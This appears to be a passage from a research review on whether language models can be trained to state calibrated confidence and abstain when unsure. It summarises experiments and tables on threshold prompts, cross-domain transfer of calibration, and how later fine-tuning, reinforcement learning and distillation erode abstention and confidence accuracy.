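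The announced points affected the models' decisions much less than their size would suggest. A right answer earned 1, an error −1 and an abstention 0.4, so a model should have answered only when it was more than 70% sure. But all three models got more than 30% of their answers wrong, from 32% for Gemini to 52% for Llama-3-8B, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining.

Zong and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini with extreme point values. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 points moves the threshold for answering from 70% to above 99% confidence, but about 42% of the answers the model gave were still wrong. They then made an abstention worth 40 points and a right answer worth 1, so abstaining was always the better choice. The model became more cautious but still gave 68% of its right answers. Offering a reward for abstaining affects the model's behaviour more than the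 exact point values do.

### The reply format and the threshold

Moon tested this difference directly in 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at successive stages of training) from four fully open models with three to eight billion parameters. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' rule, which gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for an error. Some prompts added an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The comparison used 500 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA.

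At t = 0.75, the added line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Moon also tested eight other open models, four of which appear below.

| Abstention rate | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | With reply line, t = 0.5 | With reply line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
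| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 59% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |

A rate of 93% can't rise much, but the rates for Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B could have, and they changed by only about 3 points. Other changes of wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, stating the rule as point penalties gave an abstention rate of 24%, two paraphrases gave 35% and 10%, and an instruction to keep the reply short gave 9%. Permitting "I don't know" without stating a threshold gave 55%.

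Individual decisions were often inconsistent across thresholds when the prompt contained the rule but not the reply line. On 40% of questions, the final version of OLMo 3 abstained at one threshold but answered at a higher one. The average across the 12 checkpoints was 13.5%. A model with fixed beliefs that followed the rule would never reverse in this way. Some of these reversals may be noise, and the stated threshold might itself change the model's beliefs.

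With the reply line, decisions were nearly consistent, and the few answers the models gave were well chosen. At t = 0.75, 84% of these answers were right, compared with 47% when the models had to answer every question. Picking the same number of answers by P(True) gave no clear improvement. The models could therefore distinguish good answers from bad ones, but they abstained far too often for a threshold of 0.5. At t = 0.5 they answered only 7% of the questions, whereas applying an external threshold to recalibrated P(True) gave answers to 46%, of which 71% were right.

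Moon then told the models the probability that their own answer was right, so they didn't have to estimate it. The prompt repeated the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching sharply at it. The average was 0.18 when the prompt described the choice without an actual question. With real questions, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 0.31, so they could use a supplied probability to some extent, but their ordinary abstentions barely changed when the threshold did.

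The external threshold used the number correctly by construction, but how much it helped depended on which questions supplied the labels used to calibrate it. With labels from the test questions, it scored clearly higher than the reply line at t = 0.5 for all 12 checkpoints, but there was no clear difference on average at t = 0.75. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, it answered 29% of the questions and scored below always abstaining. When it was calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious but still clearly beat the reply line at t = 0.5. Too much caution withholds right answers, while too little lets through answers that the user's threshold should have blocked.

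### Training a model to follow the number

Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 to apply the threshold t when deciding whether to answer, using 2,276 TriviaQA questions. The training target was an answer when the recalibrated P(True) exceeded t and "I don't know" otherwise. Some training prompts stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, some stated no threshold, and some told the model never to abstain.

The trained model answered 31% of the test questions at t = 0.5 and none at 0.9. At thresholds absent from training, it answered 4% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.75, so its answer rate fell as the threshold rose, as it should. But it answered only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more than at 0.5. At 0.75 it did no better than always abstaining.

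The learned abstention also disappeared easily. When Moon added an instruction to keep the reply to a few words, the share of questions answered at t = 0.75 rose from 1% to over 92%. When the prompt stated penalties instead of thresholds, the model answered 32% to 42% of the questions, and heavier penalties did not make it answer fewer. Its choices of which to answer were no better than those of a copy trained on another model's labels, which suggests that it had learned which questions are generally hard rather than which ones it would get wrong.

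Training on four thresholds solved part of the problem. The model answered 64% of the questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and its decisions were inconsistent on only 0.1% of questions. It also scored above always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, which were not used in training. But it failed a test that Moon had fixed beforehand, because its decisions at each new threshold matched the training rule for that threshold no better than the rule for a neighbouring one. It also stopped abstaining when given the instruction to be brief. This version was trained on 50% more examples, so the additional thresholds may not account for all of the improvement.

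The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. With the original two thresholds, its score at the unseen t = 0.75 rose from −0.05 to +0.09, where always abstaining scores 0. Training on its own labels also led to better choices than training on another model's, so it had learned something about its own errors. The two models may differ because of their training data. At t = 0.9, only 3% of OLMo 3's training questions had an answer as the target, compared with 29% of Qwen's, so OLMo 3's data contained little to teach it anything but constant refusal at that threshold. The Qwen result and the four-threshold result each come from a single training run.

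Moon's models have between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and in three model families the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. Mohamadi and colleagues' specialised models and GracefulRL are also small, so small size alone doesn't prevent selective abstention. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold t rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

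## Whether calibration carries over to new domains

Moon trained OLMo 3 to abstain, but a request to keep answers short was enough to undo this behaviour. Users also ask about subjects that the developer did not train for, which is a larger change.

In 2022, Lin and colleagues showed that a language model can learn to express its uncertainty in words, and the Anthropic researchers who proposed P(True) trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) concluded that *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) point out that Lin and colleagues worked in a single domain, and Kapoor and colleagues with a single kind of confidence task.

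### Three subjects in training and three others in the test

Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU-Pro), school mathematics with numerical answers (GSM8K) and trivia with short written answers (TriviaQA). They sampled several answers to each training question and trained the model to give the most common one, with a confidence equal to how often answers with that much agreement had been correct. For example, if seven of ten samples agree and such answers are right half the time, the target confidence is 50%.

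On new questions from the three training subjects, GPT-4.1-mini's average ECE fell from 0.59 to 0.06 and its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.77. The researchers then tested it on medical cases (MetaMedQA), legal reasoning (LegalBench) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). AUROC rose on all three, by 0.04 to 0.06. ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.18 in medicine and from 0.33 to 0.20 in law, but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA. Accuracy hardly changed, so the gains came from changes in the model's confidence.

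Another experiment in the same paper suggests why discrimination and calibration behaved differently. A copy of the model was trained to state the raw share of agreeing samples instead of converting it into an accuracy. On the training subjects, its AUROC was about the same as with the conversion, but its ECE was 0.23 to 0.40, compared with 0.04 to 0.08. The model's ability to rank its answers therefore came from the agreement between samples, which can be measured without labels, while the right level of confidence came from a conversion fitted to the training subjects. The same agreement may correspond to a different accuracy in a new subject, especially where a model repeats a misconception on every run.

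Steyvers and colleagues also had the model choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, instead of stating its confidence as a percentage. Training on these comparisons improved neither the ECE nor the AUROC of the stated percentages, and training on percentages did not improve the comparisons. A model with one general sense of its own knowledge should have been able to do both tasks after learning either. Training on both tasks together worked better. In the three new subjects, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE was then between 0.13 and 0.15, and its AUROC was 0.03 higher on average than after training on percentages alone. With Llama, the combined training improved the percentages but made the comparisons slightly worse than training on comparisons alone.

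### From mathematics to science and trivia

Finlay and colleagues trained only on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. In their method, CALIBER, a model states its confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. The first is trained to match the share of the model's attempts at the problem that succeed, and the second to match whether that particular answer is right. They tested the confidence stated after answering on GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

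ECE fell on every new dataset, for both a 7-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter model. AUROC clearly rose in five of the six cases. The exception was the smaller model on GPQA, where ECE fell from 0.419 to 0.093 but AUROC stayed at 0.58. The model answered 38% of those questions correctly, and stating 38% confidence every time would have given it a Brier score of 0.236, slightly better than the 0.246 it achieved. On SimpleQA, it answered only 5% correctly. Its Brier score there fell from 0.585 to 0.163, but stating 0% confidence every time would have scored 0.05.

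Two of Finlay and colleagues' baselines provide a fairly clean test of whether confidence carries over better when the model states it after an attempt. Both had the same target, the share of successful attempts, but they differed in when the model stated its confidence. Across the three new datasets, the larger model's AUROC averaged 0.76 when it stated its confidence after answering and 0.52 when it stated it before.

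The version that stated its confidence beforehand had learned little except its success rate in training. A model that stated 80.5% on every question would have had almost the same ECE and Brier score on all four datasets. This version's ECE was an excellent 0.023 in mathematics, where 83% of its answers were right, but 0.756 on SimpleQA. The training method caused part of this failure. All attempts at a question share one target, so if the early estimates barely differ, their rewards barely differ either, and the model has little to learn from. CALIBER avoids this by training the early estimate alone for the first 100 to 400 steps.

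Calibration in mathematics didn't predict which model would transfer better. When Finlay and colleagues swapped CALIBER's two targets, the smaller model's ECE in mathematics was 0.024, marginally lower than the original version's 0.028, but its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.529, compared with the original's 0.296. Attempting a question also changed the smaller model's confidence only slightly. On the new datasets, it raised its estimate by an average of 5 percentage points after a right answer and lowered it by 3.6 after a wrong one.

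### New questions in a familiar format

Subject, difficulty and answer format all changed together in these experiments. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, kept the format fixed in one of their tests. They trained four models with seven or eight billion parameters on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and tested them on TriviaQA. They measured confidence by how much a model's sampled answers agreed in meaning. The average ECE was 0.085 before this training. Two existing calibration training methods raised it, to 0.11 and 0.65. Their own method, CALM, lowered it to 0.067, although a simplified version raised it to 0.10. CALM fits the training answers while also pushing the model to spread its probability more widely, so it reduces confidence in general instead of matching it to accuracy in one domain.

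In a second test, they trained four models on general instructions and measured the probabilities that the models gave to the options in multiple-choice exams. CALM reduced the ECE of all four, though Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%.

| Study and model | Trained on | Tested on | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini | Exams, school mathematics, trivia | New questions on the same subjects | 0.59 → 0.06 | 0.60 → 0.77 |
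| | | MetaMedQA | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| | | LegalBench | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
| | | TruthfulQA | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | Mathematics | New mathematics problems | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 |
| | | GPQA | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 |
| | | TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 |
| | | SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 |
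| Finlay and colleagues, 30 billion parameters | Mathematics | New mathematics problems | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
| | | GPQA | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| | | TriviaQA | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| | | SimpleQA | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |
| Jin and colleagues, average of four models | General instructions | Multiple-choice exams | 0.171 → 0.078 | – |
| | PopQA | TriviaQA | 0.085 → 0.067 | – |

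### Abstention on other kinds of question

Abstention transferred much less well in *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used TimeQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on a date, each with a long document to consult. Some questions have no answer, such as one asking who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, when she had already divorced. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on worked examples and then applied reinforcement learning.

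Before training, the model declined 1,266 of the 1,531 unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, but it also declined 1,047 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easier part of TimeQA, it declined only 11 unanswerable questions and 4 answerable ones. After training on the harder part, it declined only one unanswerable question. On two multiple-choice tests, training on the easier part also reduced correct abstentions, from 36 to 5 out of 240 on HellaSwag and from 18 to 8 out of 240 on MMLU.

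The reward may explain much of this. Recognising an unanswerable question earned 1 point, a right answer earned up to 2, and a wrong decision or an entirely wrong answer earned nothing. Only 12.4% of the easier questions were unanswerable. A model that can't tell which ones they are earns about 0.12 points per question by always abstaining, and more by always answering, even if it gets only a tenth of the answerable questions right. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share of unanswerable questions to half, the model abstained every time. Training with such a reward can teach a general habit of answering or declining, which then appears in other domains.

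Supervised fine-tuning instead made Qwen2.5-7B abstain far more often but less accurately. After the model was trained on the easier part of TimeQA, its correct abstentions on SQuAD rose from 193 to 1,062 and its false ones from 19 to 330, so the share that were correct fell from 91% to 76%.

### What trained confidence tracks

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what models learn when they train to predict their own accuracy. They used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions, which the models answered directly without reasoning. From the probabilities that a model gave to the options, they calculated two numbers. Accuracy is the probability of the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

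$$\text{consistency} = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \ln p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of option $j$ and $M$ is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it gives everything to one option. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. Questions that a model answers firmly but wrongly therefore show whether its confidence follows consistency or accuracy.

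The researchers trained a copy of each model, with an added output layer, to predict the original model's accuracy before seeing any answer, minimising the squared error. They trained some copies on exam questions in many subjects, some on medical questions and some on arithmetic. They then tested the copies on whole topics left out of training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology.

On those topics, predicted and actual accuracy had an average correlation of 0.73. For exam and medical questions, however, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It gave high confidence to many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted less than the 25% expected from guessing, although its accuracy was lower than that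 on many questions. In arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on every dataset to find out whether arithmetic was special or its test questions were just close to the training questions. The arithmetic test questions were multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training set included harder multiplications and other one-digit sums. The models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on exam and medical questions. The models trained on exam or medical questions followed consistency on every dataset, including arithmetic.

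They then repeated the comparison for each of 38,581 test questions, measuring its average distance in meaning from the 100 nearest training questions. As this distance increased, the predictions tended to move closer to consistency than to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

Models learned to follow consistency early in training. On exam and medical questions, they later learned the accuracy of the training questions almost perfectly, but they still followed consistency on the test topics. The researchers also retrained the models with the added layer in the middle of the network, far from the output probabilities that determine consistency. These models lost most of their ability to follow accuracy on arithmetic but still followed consistency, so the consistency signal does not come only from the output.

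On unfamiliar questions, this kind of confidence can help detect errors where the model wavers, but not errors it makes firmly. The result may not apply fully to reasoning models, which can find a mistake while working through a problem. Yax and colleagues measured correlations, which don't show whether the level of confidence was right.

### Self-knowledge or general difficulty

Yax and colleagues compare consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model gets it from its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to what an outside observer could learn from the model's record. If trained confidence is mostly the observer's kind of knowledge, another model should be able to predict the first model's errors as well as the first model can.

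Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model does. They trained Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2%. When the predictors could also see the answer given, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the right answers.

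Xiao and colleagues also trained one eight-billion-parameter model on the records of eight models. On average, its AUROC was 0.041 higher than that of predictors trained on each model separately. Its training data included no records from Qwen3-32B, yet its confidence estimates for that model were better calibrated than the model's own token probabilities, with an ECE of 0.029 against 0.073. They conclude that confidence estimation depends on learning from past results and not on introspection.

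Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such tests can hide self-knowledge. Models of similar size tend to get the same questions wrong. The three models they studied agreed in whether their answers were right or wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. A classifier that reads a second model's activations can therefore predict the first model's errors by recognising questions that are hard for both.

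To remove this shortcut, they trained the classifiers on all questions but tested them only where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a classifier using the model's own activations did better in all nine comparisons, by about 5%, but it had no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage grew in deeper layers, which fits the idea that each model retrieves its own set of memorised facts. These classifiers read only the question, so the mathematics result doesn't show whether a model learns something private about its errors while solving the problem.

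Most of what a model learns about which questions it will get wrong seems to be shared with other models, and a small part seems to be specific to that model. Moon's controls are also consistent with this, since OLMo 3 learned to abstain as well from another model's labels as from its own, while Qwen2.5-7B did better with its own. Knowledge of general difficulty transfers easily to other models but less easily to other subjects, and Xiao and colleagues' predictors likewise generalised better across models than across datasets.

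### Why ranking often transfers better than the level

Answers that a model gives consistently are usually more likely to be right, so consistency helps to rank answers in many subjects. But how likely they are to be right varies by subject, and the developer needs labels from the new subject to measure it. Xiao and colleagues' predictor had a higher AUROC on a dataset absent from its training than a predictor trained on that dataset, but it needed recalibration on 5% of the new data to match the other predictor's ECE. Terven and colleagues' selector and the critic in Wu and colleagues' experiment also kept more of their ranking ability than of their calibration.

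Some models keep or improve their ECE in new domains without getting better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. After supervised training on mathematics, Wang and colleagues found that ECE in other subjects nearly halved while AUROC fell. Ni and colleagues' companion kept its average ECE on factual questions but lost much of its discrimination. Finlay and colleagues' smaller model became much better calibrated on GPQA but no better at ranking its answers. The original models in the Wang and Finlay studies were badly overconfident, so lowering confidence across the board would improve ECE without any judgement about individual answers. A fall in ECE is therefore weak evidence of transfer when the original model was overconfident on the test.

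The difficulty of the new questions explains some of the loss of calibration. For Finlay and colleagues' smaller model, ECE rose as accuracy fell, from 0.028 in mathematics (78% right) to 0.082 on TriviaQA (63%), 0.093 on GPQA (38%) and 0.296 on SimpleQA (5%). But difficulty is not the only cause, because the larger model's ECE was 0.025 on GPQA and 0.111 on TriviaQA even though its accuracy was almost the same on both (58% and 57%). Distance from the training data probably matters too, since science problems that require reasoning are closer to mathematics than trivia is. In Yax and colleagues' question-level test, distance accounted for about a quarter of the variation in which signal the confidence followed.

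Calibration can fail to carry over even when the answer format stays the same. Yax and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, and most of the training methods that Jin and colleagues tried made calibration worse from one set of short factual questions to another. Steyvers and colleagues' comparison task shows that changing how a model is asked for its confidence can block transfer by itself. Their results are weaker evidence about answer formats, because each subject they tested had its own format.

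### Where studies conflict and averages mislead

Studies reach opposite conclusions about how well learned calibration generalises. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) trained tool-using agents with calibration rewards, which cut ECE by up to 68%, with consistent improvements inside and outside the training domain. The paper concludes that the agents acquired "a fundamental understanding of confidence". *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) moved confidence classifiers between factual recall, logic and mathematics and found no stable benefit, although the classifiers did transfer between datasets that required similar reasoning.

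Similarity between domains may account for some of the disagreement. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) trained models on mathematics and tested them on programming, and vice versa, and its new method remained better calibrated than the rival methods. Both subjects reward careful step-by-step work. The number of training subjects may also matter. Wang and colleagues' supervised training used only mathematics and lowered AUROC in other subjects, whereas Steyvers and colleagues trained on three subjects and raised it. In Steyvers and colleagues' comparison task, training on a single subject improved performance on the others little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. These results agree with Wald and colleagues' argument for training on many domains, but the models used by Wang's and Steyvers's teams also differed greatly in size.

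Relative improvements can make transfer look better than it is. The ECE of Finlay and colleagues' smaller model on SimpleQA fell by 59%, but its Brier score was still worse than a constant confidence of 0% would have given. One method's lead over another can also be limited to the training domain. After *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recalibrated several models on examples from the training domain, RLCR had a lower ECE there than the paper's own method, CARE, but CARE matched or beat RLCR on other datasets.

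Averaging over models can hide changes in calibration. Jin and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, fitting it outside the test domain. On multiple-choice exams, ECE rose from 0.178 to 0.251 for Llama-3.1 and from 0.058 to 0.095 for Vicuna, but fell for the other two models, so the average barely changed, from 0.171 to 0.170. Fitting the temperature on the exam questions themselves reduced Llama's ECE to 0.022.

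A model's average calibration scores can improve even if it gets no better at judging which of its answers are right. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training lowered an agent's average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, while its success rate was 0.057. The researchers attribute much of the fall in ECE and Brier score to the agent learning how rarely it succeeded, and they use other measures to show that it could tell its successes from its failures.

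Tests on which the original model was already well calibrated are more demanding, because a general cut in confidence does not help there. Steyvers and colleagues' training worsened calibration on one such test, TruthfulQA, and RLCR worsened it on another, CommonsenseQA. But CALM reduced Vicuna's ECE on the multiple-choice exams from 0.058 to 0.038.

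## Whether calibration survives later training and appears in released models

Most of the experiments so far tested models soon after their calibration or abstention training. In practice, a developer may later train the model for other purposes, and customers may fine-tune it on their own data. This further training usually doesn't reward calibration.

### Abstention at successive training stages

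Tülu 3 is a family of open models built on Llama 3.1. Its developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training, which let *AbstentionBench* measure how each stage affected abstention. The models first went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, which makes preferred responses more probable than rejected ones. The last stage was reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check.

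The team measured recall, or how often the model abstained when it should have. In most of the benchmark's six situations, recall rose during the first two stages and fell during reinforcement learning. On questions with missing details, recall had already fallen sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions. Results for the 70-billion-parameter version were consistent with these.

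The team also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions that the team had made unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. They expressed more doubt in their written reasoning but still gave definite final answers. Letting one of the models reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions without making it abstain more on unanswerable ones.

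The team suspects that rewards for correct answers push models towards definite replies. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two reasoning models was a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The results come from models from 2024 and early 2025. They concern questions that nobody could answer, so they don't show what happens to a model's judgement of its own knowledge.

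### Confidence rises, and accuracy may not keep up

When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for correctness alone, its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so its confidence differed less between answers.

On-policy distillation, another common kind of later training, can have a similar effect. The model answers a question, and a second copy that has also seen a solution or other help supplies the training target for each token. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that this help makes the second copy nearly certain. If the response ends with a stated confidence, the model learns to imitate that near-certainty without having the same information.

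They tried two distillation methods on two models, using science questions and tool use. Stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between average confidence and accuracy narrowed every time. They nevertheless describe the rise in confidence as worsening overconfidence. With one method, Qwen3-8B's confidence on science questions rose from 90% to 97% while its accuracy rose from 31% to 49%. Distillation more clearly damaged how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On tool use, the share of pairs in which the right answer had strictly higher confidence than the wrong one fell from 40% to 9%, because the model stated almost the same confidence every time.

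Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data from seven tasks. They measured confidence with label probabilities for classification tasks and a version of P(True) for the rest.

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
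| Preference training | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning and preference training made confidence less reliable, although ECE fell in both cases, which they attribute to higher accuracy. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points with reinforcement learning, which could account for most of the improvement in ECE, and by 3.1 points with preference training, which could account for about two thirds of the improvement there. Only the drop in AUROC after preference training clearly supports their conclusion.

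Supervised fine-tuning did much better because it applied log loss, a proper scoring rule, directly to the probabilities that Xie and colleagues later measured. They recommend a short round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning to restore calibration. Calibration would then be the last step of training, and the developer would repeat it whenever they trained the model again.

Calibration suffers most when confidence rises but accuracy does not. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models on three instruction-following datasets, mostly in widely used languages. They tested the models on exam questions translated into 42 languages (GlobalMMLU) and 29 languages (MMLU-ProX), using the probabilities of the answer options as confidence. In Yoruba, which was absent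 from the tuning data, confidence rose but accuracy stayed the same. The table gives averages over all languages for two of the tuning datasets.

| Model and tuning data | GlobalMMLU accuracy, before → after | GlobalMMLU ECE, before → after | ECE with label smoothing | MMLU-ProX ECE, before → after | ECE with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, OpenHermes | 32.6% → 37.2% | 0.051 → 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.040 → 0.171 | 0.087 |
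| Gemma2-2B, Tulu3Mixture | 32.6% → 35.9% | 0.051 → 0.185 | 0.043 | 0.040 → 0.100 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B, OpenHermes | 35.4% → 37.2% | 0.041 → 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.150 → 0.132 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B, Tulu3Mixture | 35.4% → 39.1% | 0.041 → 0.066 | 0.046 | 0.150 → 0.129 | 0.107 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenHermes | 43.1% → 43.9% | 0.023 → 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.143 → 0.159 | 0.153 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu3Mixture | 43.1% → 44.0% | 0.023 → 0.073 | 0.038 | 0.143 → 0.163 | 0.148 |

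ECE rose in ten of the twelve cases, though often only slightly. The exceptions were Mistral-7B's two results on MMLU-ProX, where its accuracy rose by 4 and 7 points. Label smoothing reduced the ECE of the tuned models in all twelve cases. It trains the model to give the correct token slightly less than 100% probability and spread the remainder over the other tokens, which discourages extreme probabilities. Huang and colleagues applied it only to the tuning data, so they didn't need examples in the other languages.

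### The same training can help one signal and ruin another

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems, using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation from a larger model. They measured how strongly each model's next-token probabilities favoured a few tokens at different points in a response.

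This signal, measured before the model started reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.59 for predicting which problems the original model would solve. Distillation raised the figure to 0.64, supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 0.53 and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.32. An AUROC below 0.5 means the model tended to be more confident about the problems it failed than the ones it solved. A system using a threshold set on this signal before reinforcement learning would afterwards have favoured the problems the model was more likely to fail.

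The signal from the completed reasoning changed in the opposite way. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem, kept the most confident tenth and took the most common answer. Compared with a vote among all the solutions, this raised the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same method lowered the accuracy of the other two trained models by about 5 points each.

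*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) also found that fine-tuning on a task had no consistent effect on confidence measures. It tested 216 combinations of task, model and measure, using measures based on token probabilities or on differences between samples. After fine-tuning, the measure was worse at ranking answers by quality in 112 combinations (statistically significantly so in 43) and better in 104 (significantly so in 47). Results from before fine-tuning did not show whether a measure would improve or get worse, so a developer would have to test it again each time.

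### Fine-tuning on something else

In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) first checked that two released assistants, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, abstained appropriately when asked about things they could not know. They then fine-tuned the models on new facts, some invented and some from news reports published after the models' original training. Afterwards, they asked about other things the models could not know.

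After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, human judges found no appropriate abstentions in any of the six combinations of model and dataset. When asked whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025 (Pope Francis's), the original Llama model replied that it had no information. A copy fine-tuned on unrelated invented facts by training only a small set of added weights answered "Ringo Starr's".

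This was a severe test, because the training rewarded the models for definite answers to questions they previously could not answer. Fine-tuning on a writing style might do less damage. Mixing in examples of abstention kept the rate of appropriate abstention between 49% and 81%. Shen and colleagues' own method kept the rate at 95% or more. Their method freezes most of the weights and penalises changes in the model's replies when an invented name replaces the subject of a training question.

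In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that such training damages the expression of uncertainty but leaves the underlying knowledge intact. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, it was much less likely to decline questions with false premises. But a simple classifier on the model's activations could still separate these from sound questions, even when they had trained it on the original model. As Wagner's results showed, such a classifier may partly be recognising how the questions are worded.

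Only 60 updates of refusal training restored much of the lost score, which suggests that the model had not lost the ability. However, Shi and colleagues measured recovery with the F1 score, which a model can raise by refusing nearly everything. If half the questions are unanswerable, refusing all of them gives an F1 of 67%. In their main comparison, refusal training made the model refuse more often but no better at choosing which questions to refuse. Its F1 on false-premise questions rose from 57% to 69%, while the difference between its refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 23 points to 21.

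Their own repair returns selected neurons to their earlier values and adjusts them to fit the rest of the fine-tuned model. It had the same weakness on false-premise questions, where the difference fell to 18 points. The difference grew by 9 to 22 points on the other four test sets, so the repair restored some selective abstention.

Later training can also worsen stated confidence. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measured stated confidence on TruthfulQA after fine-tuning models for other tasks. In one setting, ordinary fine-tuning raised the Brier score by 14.7 points on a scale of 100. The proposed method, which adjusts the size of updates according to the loss, still raised it by 9.1 points.

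Abstention can also fade within a single fine-tuning run. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, replaced the responses in 2.5% of the training examples with abstentions. They chose the examples by estimating how much each one encouraged or discouraged abstention. Replacing responses that already encouraged abstention often produced a large early rise that gradually shrank, while replacing those that most discouraged it could produce a slower rise that kept growing. The pattern varied between the four models they tested.

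None of these experiments started with a model trained on a proper scoring rule. No published study appears to have trained a model that way, fine-tuned it on unrelated data with no reward for confidence, and then measured its calibration again. Wang and colleagues trained for calibration first, but the reinforcement learning that followed in their main experiments also rewarded calibration.

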